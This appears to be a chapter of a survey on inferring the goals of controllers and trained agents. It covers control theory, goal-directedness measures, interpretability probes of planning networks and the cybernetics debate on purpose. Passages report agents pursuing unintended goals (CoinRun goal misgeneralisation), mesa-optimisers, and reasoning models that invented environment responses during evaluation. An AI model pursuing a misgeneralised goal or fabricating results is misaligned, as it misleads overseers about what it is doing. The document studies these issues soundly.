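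A weak correlation is therefore not a reliable sign of control. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, lists as a prediction of perceptual control theory that input and output will have no reliable statistical relationship. But a proportional controller with a gain of 4 always acts with −4 times the error, so the correlation between its error and its action is −1. The variance ratio detects control in both cases, since the controller's ratio would be 41 under the disturbance in the numerical example, slightly better than the person's 39.

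### How closely simple models match individuals

Simple feedback models reproduce people's tracking movements closely. Marken reports in *Nature of Control* that a practised person's mouse movements typically correlate at about 0.99 with a model's. Later researchers had 20 adults follow a moving target and fitted a model to each person's first 15 runs. The model had four adjustable numbers: a target value, a delay, a gain and a damping constant. A week later, the difference between each person's cursor movements and those of their model averaged 1.8% of the target's range.

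Some of this success comes from the task. The researchers chose a difficulty at which each person's tracking error was below 3%, so a cursor that never left the target would also have stayed within roughly 3% of the person's cursor. Models fitted to other people did almost as well as a person's own, with an average difference of 1.9%. The fitted numbers differed consistently between people, but those differences had little effect on the movements.

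In one of Powers's experiments, the computer changed how the stick affected the cursor, so that the same movement had more effect near the edges of the screen than at the centre. Most subjects didn't notice, but they changed their stick movements to compensate. The relationship between disturbance and action therefore depended on the stick's effect on the cursor and revealed little about the subject. Powers called this a behavioural illusion. For the same reason, a close match between a person and a model is good evidence that both control the same variable but weaker evidence that they do it by the same mechanism.

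A more demanding test compares models that control different variables. In one experiment, two people moved a cursor up and down to keep it level with a target in a parallel column up to 20 cm away. They might have been controlling the vertical distance between cursor and target, or the angle of the line joining them. For a given vertical distance, this angle is smaller when the columns are farther apart.

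Both people tracked less accurately as the columns moved apart. A model that controlled the angle accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy, and one that controlled the distance accounted for 51%. The distance model could match the decline if its perception became less precise at wider separations, but this took four extra adjustable parameters. Even then, the angle model with a little random noise added matched the detailed movements better. Two people are too few to settle what everybody controls, but the result shows that the obvious candidate for the controlled variable can be wrong.

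### Beyond the tracking task

Perceptual control theory extends these findings to behaviour in general. It holds that organisms act to keep their perceptions near internal targets. Similarly, a thermostat beside a fireplace keeps its own reading on target while another room goes cold. Marken describes a hierarchy of controlled perceptions, from the loudness of a sound to the honesty of a sales pitch.

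Powers applied the theory to animals that press a lever for food. If an animal controls its rate of food intake and each pellet costs n presses, then

presses per minute = n × (target pellets per minute − free pellets per minute)

If an animal's target is 2 pellets a minute and each pellet takes 10 presses, it should press 20 times a minute. If it gets one free pellet a minute, it should press 10 times a minute, and if it gets two, it should stop. If each pellet takes 20 presses, with none free, it should press 40 times a minute. Powers wrote that, in existing observations, animals did press faster when food took more presses and did stop when enough of it was free. The exception is when food takes a very large number of presses, because the effort itself becomes a disturbance.

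Other psychologists doubted that such models would explain much. In 1960 Alphonse Chapanis, then president of the Society of Engineering Psychologists, called the feedback model an oversimplified description of "certain restricted aspects of man's behavior". Powers replied that engineers had built feedback devices to take over tasks that only people and animals had been able to do, so the machines imitated living things. His reply may be true, but it doesn't show how much human behaviour the model explains.

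Evidence from tasks other than tracking is more limited. Marken cites an experiment in which people kept the name of a chosen US president on a screen while a disturbance moved the display to earlier or later presidents. In another experiment, researchers predicted which descriptive words people would reject as inconsistent with their self-image. Researchers had also proposed several variables that people might control when catching a ball, but by 2009 nobody had run the tests needed to decide between them.

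Step 3 of the test is also much harder outside the laboratory. An experimenter can calculate how far a cursor would drift if nobody opposed the disturbance, but not how far a person's self-image would. Experiments that instruct people to keep a cursor still show that they can control it, but provide little evidence about what they control without instructions.

### The agent that ran past the coin

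Researchers can ask the same question about a trained agent by separating two possible targets that coincided in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues did this in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level and was the only source of reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully.

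They called this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a policy stays capable in a new environment but pursues something other than its intended goal. The result was evidence that the agent was not steering by the coin, but it didn't show what the agent was steering by. That could have been the end of the level, the final wall or the rightward direction, and each possibility would need its own test.

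The failure became much rarer when the researchers moved the coin in even a few per cent of the training levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues later described a similar failure in an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When a new partner visited them in the wrong order, the agent followed it anyway and lost reward.

In 2025 Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues found that an agent trained on randomly varied levels could still learn the wrong goal if too few levels distinguished it from the right one. Concentrating training on levels where the agent's score fell furthest below the best possible made this failure less likely, but did not always prevent it. Both this training method and the inference of a target from responses to disturbance rely on situations in which the possible targets require different actions.

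### Comparing an agent with a device

Formal measures turn this kind of inference into a number. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of a path through a small grid containing four balloons. A "device" follows a table that gives its next move from its last move and whatever is directly ahead. An "agent" heads for one of the balloons by a shortest route, with occasional mistakes. Each explanation assigns a probability to the path, averaged over all the possible tables or goals. If the two explanations start out equally likely, then

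P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)]

Each score below is the negative natural logarithm of the path's probability under one explanation. Lower scores are better, and an explanation that scores 1 lower than another makes the path about 2.7 times as probable.

| Path | Score as a device | Score as an agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
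| following walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| to a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
| random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | device, narrowly |

The results depend on which explanations Orseau and colleagues allowed. The path that changes direction is classified as an agent's only because they let an agent change its goal. Without that option, its agent score would be 92.1 and it would be classified as a device's. An agent whose goal was to patrol the walls would also look like a device, because patrolling isn't one of the four goals they allowed. The random path has a 92% probability of coming from a device even though neither explanation fits it well.

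Orseau and colleagues consider a thermostat a borderline case because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions. For a network trained to play the board game Go, a mechanical description would consist mostly of a long list of numerical weights, while "it wants to win" is short. The network would therefore count as an agent even if it never searched through possible moves, which conflicts with Hubinger and colleagues' requirement that an optimiser search.

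### Changing what actions do

Orseau and colleagues' calculation only requires watching a system. To apply Kenton and colleagues' criterion, an experimenter changes the effects of the system's actions, gives the system a chance to adapt and checks whether its policy changes.

For the CoinRun agent, the target we infer depends on whether we test the training process or the trained policy. If somebody moves the coin and training continues, the policy should learn to fetch it, so by this criterion the training process pursues the coin. If training has stopped, the policy keeps running to the end of the level.

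Kenton and colleagues also use interventions to separate ends from means. Suppose a mouse learns to press a lever because it releases cheese. If the lever stops releasing cheese and the mouse, after time to learn this, no longer cares about pressing it, then pressing was only a means. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) note two drawbacks of the criterion: someone has to label by hand which variables describe events and which describe the rules behind them, and the criterion gives only a yes-or-no answer.

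### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues propose a graded measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. It asks how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming a goal than by assuming random choice:

score = average log-probability of the actions under the best goal-based model − average log-probability under random choice

For a single decision, the goal-based model gives each action a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). The utility function expresses the goal, and β measures how reliably the system pursues it. Varying β allows the model to include agents that pursue a goal imperfectly.

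In their example, a mouse finds cheese on its left or right with equal probability and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best model predicts this move with probability 0.8. Its average log-probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random choice, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always moved away from it would also score 0.69, because its behaviour would be equally predictable from the position of the cheese.

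The same measure can describe the problem in CoinRun. Suppose that one mouse always goes to the cheese and another always goes right:

| Mouse | Possible goal | Score if the cheese is always on the right | Score if its side is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| always goes to the cheese | cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| always goes to the cheese | right-hand side | 0.69 | 0 |
| always goes right | cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
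| always goes right | right-hand side | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The scores fully distinguish the two mice once the cheese's side varies, but no amount of observation can do so while it stays on the right. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure applies only to the conditions under which it is calculated. They suggest that interventions like Kenton and colleagues' might distinguish real goals from those that merely coincide with them.

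They also tested the measure in a small grid with a cliff and wind. The score fell towards zero as they made the policy's actions more random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal area, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of aiming at it. When they had a neural network search for the goal that best predicted the policy's moves, the score stayed higher. The policy always headed for the nearest part of the goal area, so a goal consisting only of those squares predicted its moves better than the true reward did.

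The best-fitting goal can therefore be narrower than the one that produced the policy. A means to a goal can also look like the goal itself. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system influences one variable only through another, it scores at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the final one. For example, if a thermostat affects its owner's comfort only through the room's temperature, it will seem at least as directed at temperature as at comfort.

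The choice of variables can make the measure meaningless. If the candidate goals can refer to the actions themselves, any policy that always takes the same action in the same situation gets the maximum score, because one of those goals is "do exactly what this policy does". But a system that reliably pursues something nobody thought to measure may get a low score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as the evidence provided by a particular set of variables, so a low score does not prove that the system has no goal.

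Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid choosing a particular goal. They compare how likely a policy is to result from two procedures:

goal-directedness = P(policy | near-optimal for a random reward) / P(policy | chosen at random)

They generated 10,000 random environments, each with ten states and four actions, and trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of policy. The most useful clue was whether the policy chose to stay where it was. A policy chosen at random stays in about a quarter of states, whereas a near-optimal one mostly stays only where the reward makes it worthwhile. The measure therefore depends on which rewards the researchers consider likely, much as Orseau and colleagues' result depends on their list of balloons.

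### Ability and effort in language models

A system can also miss a target because it lacks the ability to reach it. As *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes, consistent failure may reflect limited capability and not the absence of a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by measuring how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

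goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The best tower is 19 cm, random choice averages 14 cm, and the model's separately measured skill at judging heights should let it average 18 cm. If it averages 17 cm, its score is (17 − 14)/(18 − 14) = 0.75. If it averages 18 cm, its score is 1, even though it hasn't found the best tower every time.

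Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks with three to five simulated blocks. Each measurement of a block was noisy, so a careful builder would measure it several times. Every model took fewer measurements when judging heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking any.

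In another task, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of similar height and build them, while the environment disturbed it by replacing 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserting passages from Wikipedia. No model did this perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as their abilities allowed, so they scored close to 1. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building specified towers but did no better than the others on the whole task, so its score was lower.

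The models ranked similarly across all four main tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a fairly stable property. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they remained well below what its abilities allowed. The scores are out of date, since the researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025 and left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's responses.

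A model with a low score may still have a goal. Everitt and colleagues measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt, and training may have taught it to keep its answers short or finish quickly as well. A model that stops measuring early may be trading accuracy for speed, much as a heating policy with a fuel penalty holds a room at 64°F instead of 65°F. Separate tests of each skill can mislead too, if a model has every skill but doesn't know how to combine them. Everitt and colleagues had to add a hint to three of the tasks so that every model would look beyond its first arrangement of blocks.

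### How the choice of disturbance affects the result

Ability also matters in simple controllers. Suppose a furnace can keep a house at most 30°F warmer than the air outside. While the outdoor temperature varies between 40 and 60°F, the thermostat holds the room near 65°F and passes the test for the controlled variable. In a cold spell between 10 and 30°F, the furnace runs all the time and the room varies between 40 and 60°F. The room warms and cools exactly as much as the air outside, so the test detects no control, even though the thermostat hasn't changed and calls for heat throughout.

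The speed of a disturbance matters as much as its size. In the sunlit room with a slow thermometer, a gain of 99 nearly cancelled the effect of steady sunlight but tripled the effect of clouds passing every 12 minutes, which multiplied the variance of the temperature swings by about nine. An experimenter who tested only with those clouds would conclude that the controller was destabilising the room, while one who tested only with very slow changes in sunlight would find almost perfect control.

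## Evidence from inside trained networks

A thermostat fails the behavioural test for control when the weather is too cold for its furnace to keep up, but anyone who opened its case would see that it was still signalling the furnace to run. Looking inside a trained network is harder because its parts are not labelled. The network turns its inputs into an action through layers of intermediate numbers, called *activations*. Researchers want to know whether any of these activations work as a target, a plan or a model.

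### Probes and interventions

A *probe* is a small program that researchers train to estimate a quantity from a network's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. To check whether a heating policy represents the outdoor temperature, researchers could record its activations on many days, fit a probe to the true temperatures on some of those days, and test how well the probe predicts the temperatures on the others.

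A probe can decode a quantity from a network even if the network never uses that quantity. For example, the frozen regulator u = −0.618x contains no copy of its penalty, x² + u². Because the action is always −0.618 times the error, the penalty always equals 3.618u². A probe could therefore compute the penalty perfectly by squaring the policy's output itself and multiplying by 3.618.

As a precaution, researchers can train a second probe on the network's raw inputs. If it does just as well, the first probe's success reveals little about the network. A stronger test is an *intervention*, in which researchers change some activations and watch what the network does. If those activations carry a plan, editing them should change behaviour in a predictable way, while random edits of the same size should not. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes interventions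 as useful because they can expose an explanation that rests only on a correlation. It also warns that their effects depend heavily on the edit's location and strength, and that an edit can activate an unintended feature.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in planner or model of the game. Its memory has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board, and the network updates them three times before each move. Earlier researchers had found that such networks solve more levels if they have to wait before moving, which suggests planning but is only behavioural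 evidence of it.

Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would consist of two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can also take the value "never". Their linear probes read only the 32 numbers for that square, which left just 160 weights to fit, but predicted both facts far better than probes that read the board itself. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The predictions became more accurate when the researchers held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra updates.

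For the interventions, they designed 25 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route, and rotated and reflected them to make 200. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on that route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They did the same for the route of a box in another 200 levels, and repeated everything with random patterns of similar size:

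| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe's pattern | Agent's route, random pattern | Box's route, probe's pattern | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns worked surprisingly often, and some did much better than others. Perhaps any large change to the squares on the short route can make the agent avoid that route. That can't explain the results in the third layer, where the probe's patterns redirected boxes about 20 times as often as random ones.

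Bush and colleagues also examined copies of the network saved during training and found that its ability to benefit from waiting appeared at about the same time as the plans that the probes could read. Their evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists mostly of examples, such as a level where the network first plans a blocked route and then replaces it with a longer one.

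These edits changed the route but not the goal, since the agent still had to put every box on a target. They are good evidence of an internal plan, but they don't reveal a part of the network that can be adjusted to change the goal, which Flint's retargetability would require.

### How the network builds its plans

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism in a separately trained network of the same design. They inspected all 96 of its memory channels, which each hold one number per square, and classified 59 as *path channels*. One, for example, is active on squares from which the agent will push a box to the right.

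Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing the same number of path channels, chosen at random, cut it by 41.3%.

Taufeeque and colleagues could also change the agent's next move by editing the channels directly. Editing the box channels worked in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for probe-based edits. Editing the channels for the agent's own movement worked in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for probe-based edits. They attribute the difference to the probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

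The network starts a route by activating path channels next to the boxes and targets. Small grids of learned weights, called *plan extension kernels*, then spread this activity one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Obstacles produce negative values, which the same kernels carry back along the route, erasing the dead end. If two routes leave a box in different directions, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger route remains.

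The researchers tested the erasing step by changing the negative values at walls to positive ones. In one level, the network then planned a route through a wall. Across 512 levels, the edit prevented the erasure in 85.1% of cases in channels for distant moves and in 48.9% of cases in channels for imminent moves, where negative values also have other uses.

Knowing the mechanism also let the researchers repair a failure in a way that watching the agent probably wouldn't have suggested. The network had trained on 10 × 10 boards and couldn't solve versions of a certain zigzag level larger than 15 × 15, because the activity faded along the route. Multiplying the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2 let it solve versions up to 25 × 25.

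The most interesting result for goal attribution is that the network seems to choose short routes without comparing their lengths. Training subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every step, and the network usually chooses the shortest route. It seems to select whichever route connects first and most strongly, which in ordinary play is nearly always the shortest. To test whether it compares lengths, the researchers placed two unfinished routes in its memory, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer one. When they left three squares to fill on the long route and two on the short one, it chose the short one.

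Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a term from Hubinger and colleagues. It generates and discards possible routes, but it is less clear whether it scores them by an explicit objective, since its preference for short routes comes from the speed at which routes grow. The researchers found similar channels and kernels in four more networks, but all five had the same design and played the same game. They also couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels, or explain why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan.

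### Memory as the slope of future cost

Many policies carry a memory, or *hidden state*, from one step to the next. Researchers usually interpret it as an estimate of whatever the policy can't observe. In *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) propose that the hidden state can instead track the *co-state*, a quantity more closely tied to action.

The co-state comes from Lev Pontryagin's theory of optimal control. It measures how much the total future cost would change if the state changed slightly and the controller acted optimally from then on. In the worked regulator, the total future cost is 1.618x², so its slope, the co-state, is 3.236x. At an error of 8 the slope is 25.9, so an extra 0.1 of error would add about 2.6 to the total. The slope also determines the best action, which here is minus half the slope at the next step. From an error of 8, the next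 error is 3.06 and the slope there is 9.89, so the action is −4.94, which matches the rule u = −0.618x.

Leeftink and colleagues prove that a policy's memory can work this way. Suppose the policy observes the full state and an action's cost is proportional to its square. If the memory starts at the right value and its update rule matches the environment's equations, it remains a linear copy of the co-state, and every action is optimal. They also derive an exact version for LQG controllers, which have only noisy, partial measurements. Like the theorems about regulators and models, these results hold only under certain conditions, and neither implies that training will produce such a memory.

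Measuring it is difficult because the state and the slope can be almost the same thing. In the worked regulator, the slope is 3.236 times the error, so any memory that tracks one also tracks the other. Leeftink and colleagues therefore used a nonlinear system, the FitzHugh–Nagumo model of a nerve cell, which the policy had to bring to rest using partial readings of its voltage. They calculated 500 optimal runs numerically. A linear probe given the true state explained 87.0% of the variation in the co-state, so a probe given the policy's memory had to explain more than roughly that much to show that the memory held information beyond the state.

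The researchers trained ten policies of each of six designs. With reward alone, only one design clearly beat the benchmark, at 90.9%. Four roughly matched it, and the LSTM, a common type of network with memory, reached 72.7%. The researchers then added a term to training that pushed the memory towards the slope estimated by the critic. With this term, five designs clearly beat the benchmark, the best with 95.0%. A memory can therefore hold the co-state, but training on reward alone mostly didn't produce this in this task. The added term also raised the returns of policies controlling two simulated humanoid robots, but in those tasks the researchers measured only performance.

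### Stable cycles in policy and environment

In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed each policy's memory and its environment as one system. The policies moved through mazes while seeing only the nearest squares, or played video games including CoinRun. Each policy attempted the same level many times and kept its memory whenever the level restarted.

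After a few attempts the policy settled on a route, and its memory then went through the same sequence of states each time. A *limit cycle* is a closed loop that nearby paths converge on. The on/off thermostat in the earlier example has one too, since its heater and the room's temperature repeat the same eight combinations.

When Li and colleagues disturbed either the environment or the memory, the system soon returned to its loop. They also started pairs of runs from almost identical states and measured how quickly the runs converged or diverged over 1,000 steps. To do this, they divided the separation at each step by the separation at the previous step and averaged the logarithms of these ratios, so a gap that shrinks by 1% per step gives about −0.01. The result was mostly negative for trained policies and positive for random networks. The loops appeared with three types of network and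 two quite different training methods.

A theorem helps explain these loops. If differences between a system's internal states tend to shrink and its input repeats, the system will settle into a repeating pattern. The researchers measured this shrinking near the loops. Restarts help supply the repeating input, but the memory must also produce actions that lead to the same observations again. Only trained networks had loops that passed this check. Li and colleagues studied only tasks with restarts, and they expect policies in other tasks might settle at a fixed point or behave chaotically instead.

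They also intervened on the memory, first identifying the patterns in it that corresponded most closely to the shape of the agent's route. When they gave an agent only those patterns from a settled loop and randomised the rest, it found its best route in about 50 steps instead of about 250. Randomising just those patterns removed the advantage. This is strong evidence that the agent uses the patterns, but it doesn't show whether they store a destination or a route. One way to tell might be to move the goal after the agent has settled and see whether it finds a new way there or keeps repeating its old route.

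### A language model's map

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (February 2026) compared what OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B did with what probes could read from it. The model received a grid as text and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. It chose a best possible move 97.3% of the time on 7 × 7 grids and 78.7% on 15 × 15 grids. Rotating or mirroring the grid made no significant difference.

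When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every trial. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of trials, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games.

A wrong move might mean that the model was pursuing a different goal or that it represented the grid incorrectly. To distinguish between these, the researchers trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. On 11 × 11 grids, a nonlinear probe identified 75.7% of the squares and a linear one 39.1%. The nonlinear probe placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average but often missed walls. This is weaker evidence than Bush and colleagues obtained using probes with 160 weights, because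 a more powerful probe can compute more of the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations.

The researchers then calculated the best moves on the reconstructed map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on this map, which suggests that many mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid and not from a failure to pursue the goal. However, some matches could be accidental, since a map with the goal slightly out of place will make some wrong moves look right. The model's behaviour also fit the real grid better overall, with about 87% of its moves being best on the real grid and 82.5% on the reconstructed map.

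Another probe tested for plans. After the model had reasoned about its move, the probe identified the next action 66.5% of the time. It identified all five of the next actions in at most 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Reasoning made the next action easier to decode, but the accuracy of decoding the map fell from 75% to 60%.

Interventions gave little support to the idea that the model uses this map. The researchers replaced some activations with ones from a grid where the agent or goal was elsewhere. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the points where the probes had read the map, didn't change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced activations in all layers at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Replacing them in all layers at the grid's text is close to showing the model a different grid, so the study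 doesn't establish whether the map guides the model's actions.

### A direction supplied from outside

In *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues found a much clearer effect by changing an input. They trained simulated robots to reach whatever goal a user requested. A learned encoder turns the current position and the goal into points in an abstract space. At every step, the policy receives the direction and distance from one point to the other, along with the robot's physical state.

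The researchers tested three trained policies in a U-shaped maze with 42 pairs of starts and goals and four initial headings. The robots reached the goal in 45.8% of trials. When the researchers reversed the direction but kept everything else the same, including the distance, success fell to 0.2%. In a second task, where a robot had to push a puck to a goal, reversal cut success from 35.9% to 2.9%, even though the robot still touched the puck often.

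These policies clearly use the direction, but it is an error signal, so reversing it makes their corrections increase the error. Reversing the error signal in the worked regulator would change its action to +0.618x, and each step would multiply the error by 1.618. Any controller that relies on its error signal would fail similarly if that signal were reversed, including a thermostat with its sensor wired backwards.

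The experiment therefore identifies an input that controls where the agent goes, but the user sets that input. Training did shape the space in which the policy receives its direction. In a similar maze, distances in that space correlated at 0.76 with the length of the shortest route and 0.69 with straight-line distance, so the encoder had learned something about the walls. By contrast, nobody gave the CoinRun agent the end of the level as a goal, so whatever it steered by came from training. To find a target of that kind, researchers would have to leave the inputs alone, edit something inside the network and see whether the agent went just as competently to a different place.

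### Does looking inside settle the question?

Internal evidence can distinguish systems that behave identically, such as a thermostat and a controller that searches for the best heater setting but switches the heater at the same moments. It can also help explain a system's mistakes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that observers can make reasonable guesses about an animal's drives, but are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs of a language model. Many combinations of goals and beliefs may then predict the same behaviour. A model that walks to a useless key might be pursuing keys, or it might have represented a door that isn't there. If the model's map of its surroundings could be read reliably from its activations, it could count against one of these explanations.

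*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, by Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard, replies that internal states need interpretation too. The paper argues that networks can implement the same goal in very different ways, so a probe trained on some may not work on others. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. Classifiers trained to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned did no better than chance.

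That is a particularly hard test, because the classifiers received only raw weights. The Sokoban researchers could watch a network's activity while it played, and they found similar structures in five networks. But all five shared one design, so the result falls far short of a general method for recognising goals in networks.

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a goal may depend partly on things outside the system. In their example, a mouse finds cheese by looking for something yellow. An intervention might show that the mouse's brain responds to yellow, but whether the mouse is looking for cheese also depends on what is yellow in its surroundings and on what we are prepared to call a goal.

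Interventions narrow the plausible interpretations of a network. "It prefers short routes" and "it takes the first route to connect" both describe the Sokoban network's ordinary play, but the experiment with the unfinished routes counted against a preference for short routes. It is still unclear whether taking the first route to connect is one of the network's goals or just a side effect of how its kernels work. More editing might reveal the mechanism in finer detail, but the answer would also depend on what it takes for a mechanism to count as having a goal.

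## Whether regulation amounts to having a goal

The modern philosophical debate about what it takes for a mechanism to have a goal began in the 1940s with the idea of feedback. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed that science could study purposes again if "purpose" meant something an observer could recognise from outside. Their essay helped start cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

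### Purpose as negative feedback

Rosenblueth and colleagues defined behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings, and divided it into successively narrower classes. Behaviour is *active* if the object supplies the energy for it, which a thrown stone does not. Active behaviour is *purposeful* if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in time or space to something else. Purposeful behaviour is *teleological* if signals from the goal correct it as it happens. Teleological behaviour may also be *predictive*, as when a cat runs towards where a mouse will be, whereas an amoeba only follows the source it reacts to.

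Some machines have no purpose by this definition. A clock runs in an orderly way but has no final condition to reach, and a gun works just as well when fired at random. A target-seeking torpedo does have a purpose. A snake's strike at a frog is also purposeful, but it isn't teleological because it is too fast for new signals from the frog to correct it.

The definition avoids an old objection to teleology, that a goal lies in the future and so can't cause what happens now. A thermostat responds to the present error, so no future temperature has to act on it. The essay also used feedback to explain a symptom of damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain. When patients lift a glass of water to their mouths, their hands swing more and more widely until the water spills. A machine that overcorrects its errors misses its goal in the same way.

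The weak point is the phrase "may be interpreted", which Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted was vague. They defended it by arguing that purpose is a physiological fact in people, since someone who decides to drink from a glass chooses a purpose and not a set of muscle movements. This argument doesn't explain what would make purpose a fact about a torpedo.

### The exchange of 1950

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected that these definitions covered too much. A motionless object surrounded by moving ones would be "behaving", because its position relative to them changes. The 1943 essay described the final condition as a "correlation" with another object, but in ordinary use any mutual relationship between two things counts as a correlation. As Tugby recounts in *Teleology* (2024), Taylor also gave the example of a pendulum. It swings back to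 its lowest point after a gust of wind, but few people would say it has a purpose.

Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless process without referring to human purposes. A torpedo's run ends with a hit, an explosion and scrap metal on the seabed, and perhaps we call the hit its goal only because its builders wanted to sink ships.

Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. Tugby reports that they seemed content to count even a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as purposeful, since purpose comes in degrees. They denied that a machine gets its goal from its designers, because a complex weapon might pursue targets that nobody intended. In an example quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback devices, a car follows a man along a road to run him down. Rosenblueth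 and Wiener asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour whether a person or a set of sensors and mechanical controls was steering.

Taylor's rejoinder argued that purposeful behaviour required a desire for some future state and a belief that the behaviour would help bring it about, which the mechanical driver might lack. Neither had to be conscious. A man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold, even if he had never thought about it. Taylor added that people don't usually have to watch their own behaviour to find out what they are trying to do. The rejoinder also raised the problem of missing goals, in which people search for things that don't exist and so can't send them corrective signals.

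The participants in this exchange disagreed about whether "purpose" describes a pattern in behaviour or the mental states that produce it, but none disputed how the machines worked.

### Persistence and plasticity

Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel developed the behavioural side of the argument during the 1950s and 1960s. Their accounts relied on two properties of goal-directed systems. *Plasticity* means that a system can reach the same state from different starting points or by different routes. *Persistence* means that it changes its behaviour to compensate for disturbances that would otherwise keep it from that state. A thermostat shows plasticity when it brings a room to 65°F from either 50°F or 60°F, and persistence when it runs the furnace longer because someone has opened a door.

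Nagel's standard example was the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90%. The kidneys remove water faster when a person drinks a lot, and the muscles release more water into the blood when the person sweats. Nagel generalised this into a definition. A system is directed towards a state G if, when a change in one of the parts that affect G would by itself take the system out of G, the other parts change in a way that keeps it in G or brings it back. The system is more strongly directed towards G if it can make up for a wider range of changes.

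This definition doesn't mention minds, and Nagel thought that any goal-based explanation could be replaced by a causal one. Talk of goals just draws attention to the end of a process instead of its beginning. Flint's optimising systems, with their target sets and basins of attraction, closely resemble Nagel's, and the test for the controlled variable is in effect a test for persistence.

### Goals that nothing reaches

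Persistence and plasticity describe systems that succeed, but goals often go unmet. In an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, a dog trapped in a cave paws at the door and seems to be trying to escape, but nothing it does gets it out. A homing missile can likewise chase a decoy, and scientists can search for a chemical element that doesn't exist.

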